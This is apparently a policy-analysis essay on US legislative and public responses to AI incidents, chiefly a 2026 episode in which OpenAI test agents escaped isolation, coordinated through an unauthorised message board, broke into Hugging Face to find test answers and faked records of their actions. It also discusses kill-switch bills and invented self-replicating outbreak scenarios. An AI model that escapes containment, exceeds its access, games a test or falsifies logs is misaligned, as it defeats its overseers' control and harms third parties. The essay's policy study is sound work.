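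Cost to industry may also help explain which bills became law, at least in 2025. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, which would have cost industry more, on the same day and with the same deaths in the news. The Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed SB 243 at first and supported it after amendments, as The Daily BS (2025) reported. TechNet, another industry group, opposed SB 243 to the end but thanked Newsom for vetoing AB 1064, according to Tech Policy Press. Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Newsom may also have believed his own objection to AB 1064, since it would have kept many teenagers from using ordinary AI tools.

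The explanation works less well for 2026. Adam's Law is expensive to comply with, and on the same day Newsom signed a ban on addictive social media features for under-16s that tech industry groups had opposed. By then, Meta had agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle a lawsuit over harm to children, and other companies faced lawsuits too, so keeping the existing law had also become expensive for the industry. That may be why OpenAI supported Adam's Law, though it also had an obvious interest in its reputation because Raine's parents were suing it.

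On this evidence, families and their lawsuits did the most to get the subject onto the agenda, and which bill passed first depended mostly on having a remedy that was simple and cheap for industry. This judgement rests on a few cases in which nearly all the favourable conditions occurred together. An intrusion that harmed people who were willing to speak publicly would be a better test.

### Does it matter who announces an incident?

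Digital Spirits instead suggests that policymakers paid attention to the incidents of July 2026 partly because AI companies, which have authority on the subject, stressed that the incidents mattered. The earlier warnings came from little-known security firms or appeared deep inside a technical document. The essay concludes that people have to construct warning shots deliberately, by finding important incidents and presenting them well.

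GTG-1002 is the obvious difficulty. Anthropic gave it a dedicated announcement and it reached front pages, yet policymakers had largely dropped it by the new year. The essay suggests two reasons: people had still directed the operation, and the public could not see its effects. If those reasons explain why GTG-1002 faded, then autonomy and visible harm matter as well as who announces an incident. A prominent announcement seems to get an incident news attention, the first step of the ladder, but not take it much further.

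The essay is probably right that somebody has to bring an incident to people's attention, but it doesn't always have to be an AI company. The parents of Setzer and Raine made their deaths public by suing; no AI company had announced them as a warning. Similarly, Senator Kefauver's staff leaked the thalidomide story.

Companies also choose which incidents to promote, presumably the ones they consider most serious, so any bigger response to prominently announced incidents could be due to their seriousness. Digital Spirits notes that OpenAI's model developed a previously unknown method of attack in July, which may partly explain why Congress and state attorneys general singled out OpenAI. The incident differed from GTG-1002 in several ways besides its announcement, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of who announced them.

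### Which incidents get counted

A longer list of incidents would allow a better test, but most public lists draw on news reports. The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that the database underrepresents minor events and overrepresents high-profile ones. The number of recorded incidents can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists have become more interested in it.

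A researcher who relies on news reports can overestimate how often AI incidents lead to law. Suppose 100 incidents happen and four lead to laws. If journalists cover only 40 of the 100, including those four, the researcher will put the rate at 10% instead of 4%. Quiet intrusions like the Mexican breach are the most likely to go unreported, so incidents with visible victims would also look more typical than they are.

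News coverage can also make evidence seem stronger than it is. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post on the database's site claiming that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where researchers can check news coverage against a more complete record, because California requires companies that test these cars on its public roads to report collisions, including those the press doesn't cover.

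## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack: what governments and the public did

Among AI incidents so far, the attack on Hugging Face is the best test of how governments might respond to a rogue AI agent outbreak. Within two months, the president, the Speaker of the House and the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing in public about whether to restrain AI. By 1 December 2026, 19 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed none of the main bills that followed.

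### The attack and its disclosure

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site.

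On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards deliberately switched off, and the models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

The number of agents became public on 26 August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a review carried out with OpenAI's cooperation. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The reviewers also found that agents had faked records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though only on a small scale.

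OpenAI's July announcement explained the attack, listed remedies and included a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue. Early coverage suggests that OpenAI benefited from being the first to explain the incident. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) complained that people were largely treating the attack as a "giant oopsie" that required no new rules. The August review then gave reformers numbers to quote, and members of Congress were soon using them.

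### How the attack rates on the five features

The attack hit a company and had no identifiable individual victims. Adam Raine's parents had campaigned against OpenAI, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not. He thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and argued that AI safety depends on openness and on giving every defender access to AI. He may sincerely hold this view, but it also fits Hugging Face's business.

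The attack also caused no vivid harm. Nobody lost a service they depended on, and the copied data left nothing to photograph. When Senator Josh Hawley later argued for a new law, he talked about agents that "crash a hospital ER" or shut down a bank, neither of which had happened.

It was publicly known from 21 July that the agents were OpenAI's, but how far the company was at fault was less clear. OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated and said the models had got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which made the escape look like an accident. Ten members of the House of Representatives later implied carelessness when they wrote of "clearly risky testing protocols". The escape could have been both accidental and careless, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure how well its models could hack and so had particular reason to expect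 surprises.

There were already many ready-made proposals. The attack was also novel. OpenAI called it "unprecedented", and Delangue thought it was possibly the first of its kind. The novelty soon faded because other companies also disclosed test escapes.

Three Mile Island is the closest match among the accidents compared earlier. Most of the reform after that accident came from a regulator that already had the power to order changes. No American agency had similar authority over how AI companies run their tests. The nearest equivalent was the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Congress had never formally authorised, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

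### The record from July to November

The table lists the main American responses and events, using the steps on the ladder from attention to enforcement.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 3 |
| 23 July | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) and four others introduce the FRONTIER Act | 3 |
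| 3 September | Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) unveil the Stop Rogue AI Act | 2, or 3 once introduced |
| 14 September | President Trump rejects new guardrails | None |
| 15 September | Ten House members ask party leaders to respond to "these warning shots" | 2 |
| 29 September | AI executives sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 2 |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on attacks by rogue agents | 2 |
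| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | None, but it changes the politics |
| November | House members launch an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | 2 |

Fifteen state attorneys general also sent a letter about the attack. Abroad, Australia began an inquiry and the European Union requested information. These responses all belong to step 2.

### Proposals that came before the attack

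The AI Kill Switch Act looks like a very fast response, since its sponsors announced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. CFO Dive reports that they highlighted the incident in their announcement and called the danger "no longer theoretical". The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

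However, the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a drafting stamp from the afternoon of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The attack therefore cannot have influenced the bill's text, though it clearly influenced how the sponsors presented the bill and may have influenced when they introduced it.

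The sponsors also had another episode in mind. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Tom's Hardware notes that the sponsors described this, not quite accurately, as the government using export law to shut the models down.

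The FRONTIER Act began before the attack, as part of a larger draft bill. On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that already required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they divided it up, and the rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

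That bill would require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) presents it mainly as a way to set national standards and avoid a patchwork of state laws, which was also the aim of the June draft.

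One part of the FRONTIER Act came from a policy entrepreneur, the nonprofit Fathom. The Act adopts Fathom's proposal that government license competing private organisations to check AI companies' safety. Fathom had promoted the idea long enough to have a worked-out model, possibly for years. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill in a statement on the day it was introduced.

Other proposals also had earlier origins. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a framework that included a federal process for testing AI models, a bill on AI agents and a fund for retraining workers. A plan that broad is very unlikely to have been a reaction to news from the same month. California, New York and Illinois already had laws on advanced models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that analysts at a law firm thought the June draft borrowed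 from those laws.

Like Kefauver in 1962, legislators therefore already had several proposals when the attack became public, but debate over theirs had barely begun, while his had been debated for years.

### Why the Kill Switch Act might not cover the attack

The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a "covered incident". The bill defines four kinds of incident:

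- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, an intention or an action from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

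The known damage at Hugging Face falls far short of ten deaths, and neither company's account includes an estimate near $100 million. But the agents faked some records of their actions, which might count as hiding what they did. They also attacked a company without being asked to, although OpenAI could argue that solving the test was the goal it had set.

The greater obstacle is that all four kinds of incident count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they escaped, so Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the new powers, and Fox News also answered "probably not".

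One could reasonably argue instead that the test was exempt but the break-in was not, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and agents that have reached the internet are no longer in one. This argument is weaker because the bill does not define the phrase "other structured testing". OpenAI could point out that the evaluation was still running while the agents were inside Hugging Face.

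It is also unclear which companies the bill covers. It applies to a company that makes an expensive AI system available to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude OpenAI's internal prototype. A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, so the bill might apply even if the prototype is excluded. But if "such technology" means one particular model, a model first released in 2026 would have earned nothing in 2025, and the newest systems would always be exempt for a while. If it means a company's AI products in general, OpenAI would probably qualify. The bill requires the department to update these definitions every year, so officials could remove the ambiguity.

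Even if the bill had been law and had applied, it would have done little. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, after the attack had ended, so a shutdown order would have come too late. The company would have had 15 days from becoming aware of the incident to report it, or until early August, but it told the public on 21 July anyway. Officials might learn more from such reports than they do now, but journalists and other legislators might not, because nonpublic information in the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

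Some exemption for testing makes sense because red teams try to make models deceive their monitors or resist shutdown, and without one a company might have to report every successful test as an emergency. The sponsors could keep the exemption for tests that stay inside their intended environment and remove it for tests that affect anyone outside. This change would take a sentence or two, yet Broadband Breakfast still listed the mismatch as an open question on 26 November, four months after the bill's introduction.

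The FRONTIER Act fits the attack better in one respect, although work on it began before the attack. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the Commerce Secretary could restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. Internal use would include testing an unreleased prototype. But the Secretary could act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a break-in that exposed limited internal data might not qualify. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before they reach that threshold.

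### What the attack added

Some of the later proposals appear to be responses to the attack and the incidents that followed it. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. The standards would cover keeping an inventory of agents, checking their security and recording their actions in logs that cannot be altered. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that NIST would have a year to write the standards and that they would be voluntary for most organisations, though federal contractors would face pressure to comply. The bill's supporters include security and internet companies such as Palo Alto Networks and GoDaddy.

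Sources disagree about when the sponsors announced this bill. Sabin reported on 3 September that they were introducing it that day. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) dates the announcement to 9 September and lists the bill as still not formally introduced a week later.

Gottheimer said he wanted organisations to know who was behind the agents on their networks. That information would have helped Hugging Face in July, when it dealt with the intruders for days before anyone connected them to OpenAI. But standards for companies that use agents would not necessarily have led a developer to isolate its own tests better. A voluntary standard also places little burden on industry, which probably helps explain the support for it.

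The ten House members, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, wrote to the leaders of both parties on 15 September, citing the findings of the August review as evidence. They argued that the public could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by companies. They asked the leaders to advance bipartisan bills before a true catastrophe, warning that Congress "may not receive another warning shot".

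Hawley's hearing on 30 September took up a different remedy, liability. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he had announced the day before that he would introduce a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. By mid-November, Crowell & Moring's list of bills included an AI Agent Accountability Act from Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy, and a bill from Trahan on liability for hacking by AI agents.

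Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing criminal law may not be enough, because some hacking offences require proof of intent and legislators wrote that requirement with people in mind. If no person intended the break-in, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. Ohm thought consumer protection law and civil lawsuits could already hold AI companies responsible in some cases, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, under which a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

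Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, focused on the companies. He recommended evaluations during development and internal use, and rules to preserve the written reasoning that models produce before they act, so that people can check it. Of the proposals at the hearing, his came closest to addressing what had gone wrong in July.

Other senators used the hearing to discuss problems they already cared about. Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China, while Ashley Moody of Florida raised fraud and harm to children. Richard Blumenthal promoted the risk evaluation bill he had introduced with Hawley the year before. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. The company said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

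### The president's refusal and the White House accord

In September reformers got unexpected support from the heads of the largest AI companies. On the 12th Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him.

On 14 September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever before called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

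Trump had some grounds for saying that the government already had power. The June export controls had quickly led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models, without any new law. But those controls concerned foreigners' access to finished products. They set no standard for isolating a test, and the government lifted them after 18 days.

Republican leaders in Congress largely followed the president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Speaker Mike Johnson as saying of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Senate majority leader John Thune was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would win support. At the Senate Republicans' policy lunch on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth.

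Delay was easy because the House had only the week of 14 September left before it recessed until after the elections. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the window for acting before then was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a kill switch bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single objection can stop. His version left the companies in control of the switch. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably for the rest of the year.

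On 29 September Trump and Johnson met privately with AI executives, and the White House announced that the executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values. The document listed "layers of controls and audits" that companies should put in place. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

Republicans who disliked regulation could cite the accord when people asked what they had done. Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, saw growing agreement that voluntary commitments would not be enough, but his party controlled neither chamber.

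### The November elections and the bills in December

That changed on 3 November, when Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also gained six governorships, which may allow states to move faster than Congress.

However, Trump can still veto what the new Congress passes. If all members vote, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Based on the results known by 1 December, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A strict AI law is therefore unlikely unless Trump agrees to it or an event changes many Republicans' minds.

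The sponsors of the July bills had more influence by December, but their bills had made little progress. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post in the House. He wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before the old Congress ended on 3 January. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if it did not pass by then.

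The FRONTIER Act had five cosponsors when it was introduced and eleven by mid-November, out of 435 House members. The main dispute was over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, such as audits and incident reporting. Civil society groups had objected to a similar provision in the June draft, and Lieu and other House Democrats had said that the draft could not serve as "the basis for productive dialogue".

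On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new AI systems. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not yet published the full text.

The same kind of dispute held up Walter B. Jones's oil spill bill until his side gave way. Trahan's new version makes that concession in advance. Whether this helps depends on who stops supporting the bill, since a single national standard is much of what Obernolte and many companies wanted from it.

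Lau and colleagues also describe the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members from both parties. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services to establish what happened and advise Congress. In July, members of Congress had to rely on OpenAI's own announcement, and independent findings arrived five weeks later. An informal group with no power to demand documents may not do much better, but it gives legislators a starting point.

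Some incoming Democratic chairs lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees. But Democrats planned to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and with majorities they will be able to issue subpoenas. Subpoenas could matter more than another bill in 2027, because companies have so far decided for themselves which incidents to make public.

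### What the public thought

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI before the attack. Hendrix cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from earlier in 2026 in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. A lack of new laws since the attack is therefore hard to blame on public opinion.

The most detailed poll after the attack is one by Reuters and Ipsos, which The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports. It surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Here are some of the results:

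| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is AI having a negative or positive effect on society? | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Would slowing down AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Which matters more, safe development or staying ahead of other countries? | 73% safe development, 23% staying ahead |

The negative share was 36% in August and had never been above 39% since the pollsters began asking in March. A rise from 36% to 39% could be chance, because the margin of error for the change between the two polls is roughly 4 points if the August sample was about the same size.

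The August poll also came after OpenAI's disclosure, so this comparison cannot show how the attack affected opinion. During the period it covers, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of AI, and industry leaders called for a slowdown. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had followed the news about those calls.

In response to another Reuters/Ipsos question, 62% feared a loss of control over AI in 2026, about the same share as in August 2025. If the attack had frightened many people who were not worried before, this number should have risen. The attack may have made already worried people more certain, or more willing to vote on the issue, but the percentage would not show that.

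On 8 October AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held that view in an AP-NORC Center poll. Like the Reuters/Ipsos question about a slowdown, the poll question was about AI in general, so people worried about jobs, schools or electricity prices could give the same answer as people worried about rogue agents.

The exit polls have this problem too. According to Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, and voters had a strong local reason to care about data centres. They passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them, and at least one new member of Congress had built his campaign on opposing a local project. Someone who voted against a nearby data centre because of its noise was not necessarily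 asking Congress to regulate AI agents.

### How much of this was due to the attack

Alexandrova's test of an event's influence on a declaration is whether the declaration mentions it. The Kill Switch Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act and the letter from the ten House members all referred to the attack, so by this test it influenced how they were presented. The attack's link to the White House accord and the new caucus is much weaker.

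The timing also suggests that Amodei's essay of 12 September mattered. For seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress responded mainly with bills that members had already drafted, and on 3 September Sabin described Washington as slow to respond. By 15 September, three days after the essay, the president, the Speaker and the Senate majority leader had all commented on AI regulation. Trump's post that week was a reply to the industry's leaders, not to the attack.

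But the industry's calls are difficult to separate from the attack. Amodei and the other executives knew about the attack when they called for a slowdown, and the incidents at their own companies may have influenced them. The attack may also have prompted some of the later disclosures by leading other companies to check their logs for similar cases. Treating all these events as rival explanations would understate the attack's influence, but treating them all as its consequences would overstate it, because concern about powerful AI had been growing for years.

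Data centres and their effect on electricity bills would have been an election issue without any rogue agents. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that includes protections for electricity customers against the costs of data centres. That bill, introduced in September, moved faster than the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, which were introduced in July and had not reached the House floor.

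In November, a scandal over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took up much of the attention left for AI policy. It began with a newspaper report on 29 October and involved the company's chief executive and suspicions that restricted chips had reached China. Legislators from both parties tried to add chip export controls to the annual defence bill, which is one of the few practical ways to get a measure through in December because Congress passes it almost every year. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported the idea. Lau and colleagues do not report a similar push for the rogue agent bills.

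On 16 November, 18 days after the first report about Nvidia, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese companies rent computing power on restricted chips abroad. The department may already have been preparing the rule, but it could also act without waiting for Congress by amending its existing system of export licences. After the Hugging Face attack, there was no comparable rule on AI tests to amend.

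## What a first self-sustaining outbreak would probably do to policy

No self-sustaining outbreak of AI agents had become public by early December 2026, so any forecast of how one would affect policy must rely on comparable events and on argument. AI governance writers have made many such arguments but reach different conclusions.

### Eight tests for a warning shot

The gloomiest forecast comes from researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI. In August 2026 they argued that a warning shot leads to effective action only if it passes eight tests:

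1. Likely: the event is plausible given what we know now.
2. Timely: it comes early enough for governments to prevent something worse.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
4. Sudden: the harm arrives within a short time, so people don't get used to it gradually.
5. Unexpected: the audience had not thought such a thing plausible.
6. Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
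7. Backlash: people turn against further AI development instead of asking for more of it.
8. Response available: well-placed advocates have a workable policy ready.

Most of the events the researchers considered fall short as warning shots in some way. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never trace it to AI, and governments would probably want more AI to develop vaccines. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would be easy to notice, but many people already expect one, and the obvious response is to buy AI for defence. The researchers concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, so waiting for one is unwise. They left rogue AI systems for later work.

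Requiring an event to pass eight tests makes success look rare. If an event had an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would pass all eight only 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). But the tests are not independent, since a sudden event is also more likely to make an impression. Ordinary legislation also doesn't require an event to pass all of them. The Exxon Valdez spill led to a law even though it was hardly unexpected after two decades of notorious tanker spills, and the attack on Colonial Pipeline led to binding rules without any backlash against pipelines. The tests are demanding because their proponents want governments to stop the race to superintelligence. An outbreak that didn't achieve that could still lead to a law on incident reporting.

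*Will there be warning shots?* is also pessimistic. It comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligent AI. It argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. AI companies could then argue that the disaster shows the need for better AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, the companies might ask to rush ahead with a pandemic-defence system.

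This objection applies well to a first outbreak. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic's experiments used models with 30 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) or fewer, and that sceptics argue AI models are too large to move around efficiently. If a small model caused the first outbreak, the leading companies could truthfully say that it was very different from their largest products, and that strict rules for those products would not have prevented it.

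### The argument that no disaster is needed

Krueger is more hopeful in *Warning Shots: A Theory*. He is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and founded the nonprofit Evitable, according to Morning Answer Chicago's *David Krueger on AI*. He finds it grim that people tell him they hope for a disaster, and he gives several reasons to think governments could act without one.

In his experience, concern about AI has grown for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. Job losses could make people want to stop AI even if no agent ever escapes. He also thinks people care about the larger danger but haven't been paying attention or don't understand it, and that harmless incidents and public statements can change this. The public often gets worked up about much smaller problems.

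He mainly argues that people compare AI with the wrong disasters. Politicians could wait for an oil spill before acting because a spill wasn't going to kill them. A single AI disaster could kill everyone, including them, so once they understand this they should treat AI as they would treat a possible war with a rival power. Governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

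The nuclear example is weaker than it looks. Governments that understood the danger early built the bomb as fast as they could. Krueger points out that after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament but never agreed on the terms. Fear of a technology can make a government want it more, especially if a rival might get it first. Events in 2026 also suggest that concern is not enough. Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI before the Hugging Face attack, but Congress had not passed any of the main bills by December.

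Krueger's point about attention is stronger. The president and the leaders of Congress began to argue about AI rules within days of Dario Amodei's September essay. If an essay can do that, a catastrophe is clearly not necessary to get AI onto the agenda, though it may still be necessary to get a law past a president who opposes one.

### The case that a real outbreak would force action

The case for expecting a strong response starts with how weak a warning the July attack was. It was a test that went wrong, it hurt nobody, and it was over before the public knew about it. A self-sustaining outbreak might also hurt nobody, but it would be more than a failed test, and it would still be going on when the public learned of it. Legislators could no longer call loss of control hypothetical, and no company could promise that it had fixed the problem.

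The agents might also be clumsy. Some writers expect badly designed or overconfident AI systems to attack long before any system could win, and expect the failed attempts to frighten governments into cooperating. On this view, the first outbreak would come from a system that could spread but couldn't stay hidden, and it would give governments clear evidence of the danger while they could still act.

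The September 2026 essay *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes its author's long-held belief that politicians and the public would crack down on AI companies once the danger became real. This was a main reason the author thought extinction unlikely. After the Hugging Face attack the author still believed it, but found that society was "still mostly not waking up".

It is also unclear how far an outbreak would change expert opinion. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study in which the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. They disagreed most about whether testers would find an AI able to replicate by itself and avoid shutdown. If testers did, the sceptics would raise their estimate of the chance of doom from 0.1% to 1%. The post treats this as a disappointingly small change, but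 a government that believed there was a 1% chance of human extinction would have more than enough reason to regulate. The experts might therefore remain sceptical of the worst outcomes and still support new rules.

People who say they will take AI agents that spread on their own seriously after a warning shot may not recognise one when it comes. The essayist Gwern argues that the idea of a warning shot is circular in practice, because an event counts as one only if it convinces the person who was waiting for it. Someone who finds an outbreak unconvincing can say that it wasn't the real warning. Legislators and experts could avoid this by stating in advance what would change their minds, such as a confirmed population of agents that had run for a month without an operator.

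The argument for a strong response is most convincing if the outbreak visibly hurts people and keeps spreading, and much less convincing if it attracts little attention or ends early.

### Three invented outbreaks

The following outbreaks are fictional. In all of them, agents copy themselves to outside computers and keep running there without anyone's authorisation.

- Quiet fraud: copies of a freely available model live on several thousand rented servers and pay the rent with small frauds. Few victims lose more than $50. A cloud company notices odd accounts after five months, and investigators find that nobody is running them.
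- Hospital deaths: agents disable the network of a large American hospital group for nine days. Ambulances have to go elsewhere and doctors cannot see test results. Four patients die, and their families speak to the press. Other copies of the agents are still running when the hospitals reopen.
- Laboratory catch: an AI company discovers that its agents have copied themselves to 40 outside machines and carried on after their task ended. It removes every copy within a week, before anyone comes to harm, and publishes an account a month later.

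The ratings in this table are judgements by analogy with earlier cases, and readers could reasonably disagree with several. Three of the eight tests each closely match one of the five features, so each matching pair shares a row. The last row uses the ladder from attention to enforcement.

| Feature or test | Quiet fraud | Hospital deaths | Laboratory catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | No | Yes | No |
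| Vivid harm (visceral) | No | Yes | No |
| Clear blame | No | Partly | Yes |
| Ready proposals (response available) | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Novelty (unexpected) | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Likely | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Timely | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Sudden | No | Yes | Partly |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Backlash | No | Partly | No |
| Furthest step within a year | 3: a bill introduced | 4: a narrow law or binding rule | 2: a place on the agenda |

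### Quiet fraud

None of this outbreak's thousands of victims would be identifiable, since most would see only a small, unexplained charge, which many banks would refund. There would be nothing to film. Investigators could show that AI was responsible by finding the model and its harness on the servers, but a freely available model carries no record of who first ran it. The outbreak therefore rates "yes" for attribution to AI and "no" for blame.

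A quiet outbreak is likely because criminals have already built something similar. Symantec used a decoy server to catch an agent that installed cryptocurrency-mining software, and the victims paid for its computing. TechRadar reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, though Symantec did not report how many attackers were behind them. That operation had human owners, but if the owners of a similar one abandoned it and it kept running, it would become a quiet outbreak.

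The outbreak rates only "partly" on novelty, because specialists would find the discovery extraordinary but most people would hear about another kind of online fraud. It also rates "partly" on timeliness, because five months would have passed but more capable agents might still lie ahead. A slow series of small thefts isn't sudden and is unlikely to turn the public against AI. The bills before Congress mostly concern large developers, but some older proposals cover cloud companies. In 2024, for example, the Commerce Department proposed making them verify the identity of foreign customers.

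After a quiet outbreak, legislators would probably introduce a bill, since doing so takes little effort and they did it within two days of OpenAI's disclosure in July. The closest precedent is the Equifax breach, which also affected many people and did little visible damage. It led to several proposals, but Congress passed only minor measures. A quiet outbreak would put even less pressure on Congress because nobody would know which company to summon to a hearing.

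### Hospital deaths

Four grieving families could sue, testify and keep attending hearings, as the parents of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine did. Those actions would matter more than the sympathy the families aroused. Television crews could film diverted ambulances from the first day, so the harm would be vivid and sudden.

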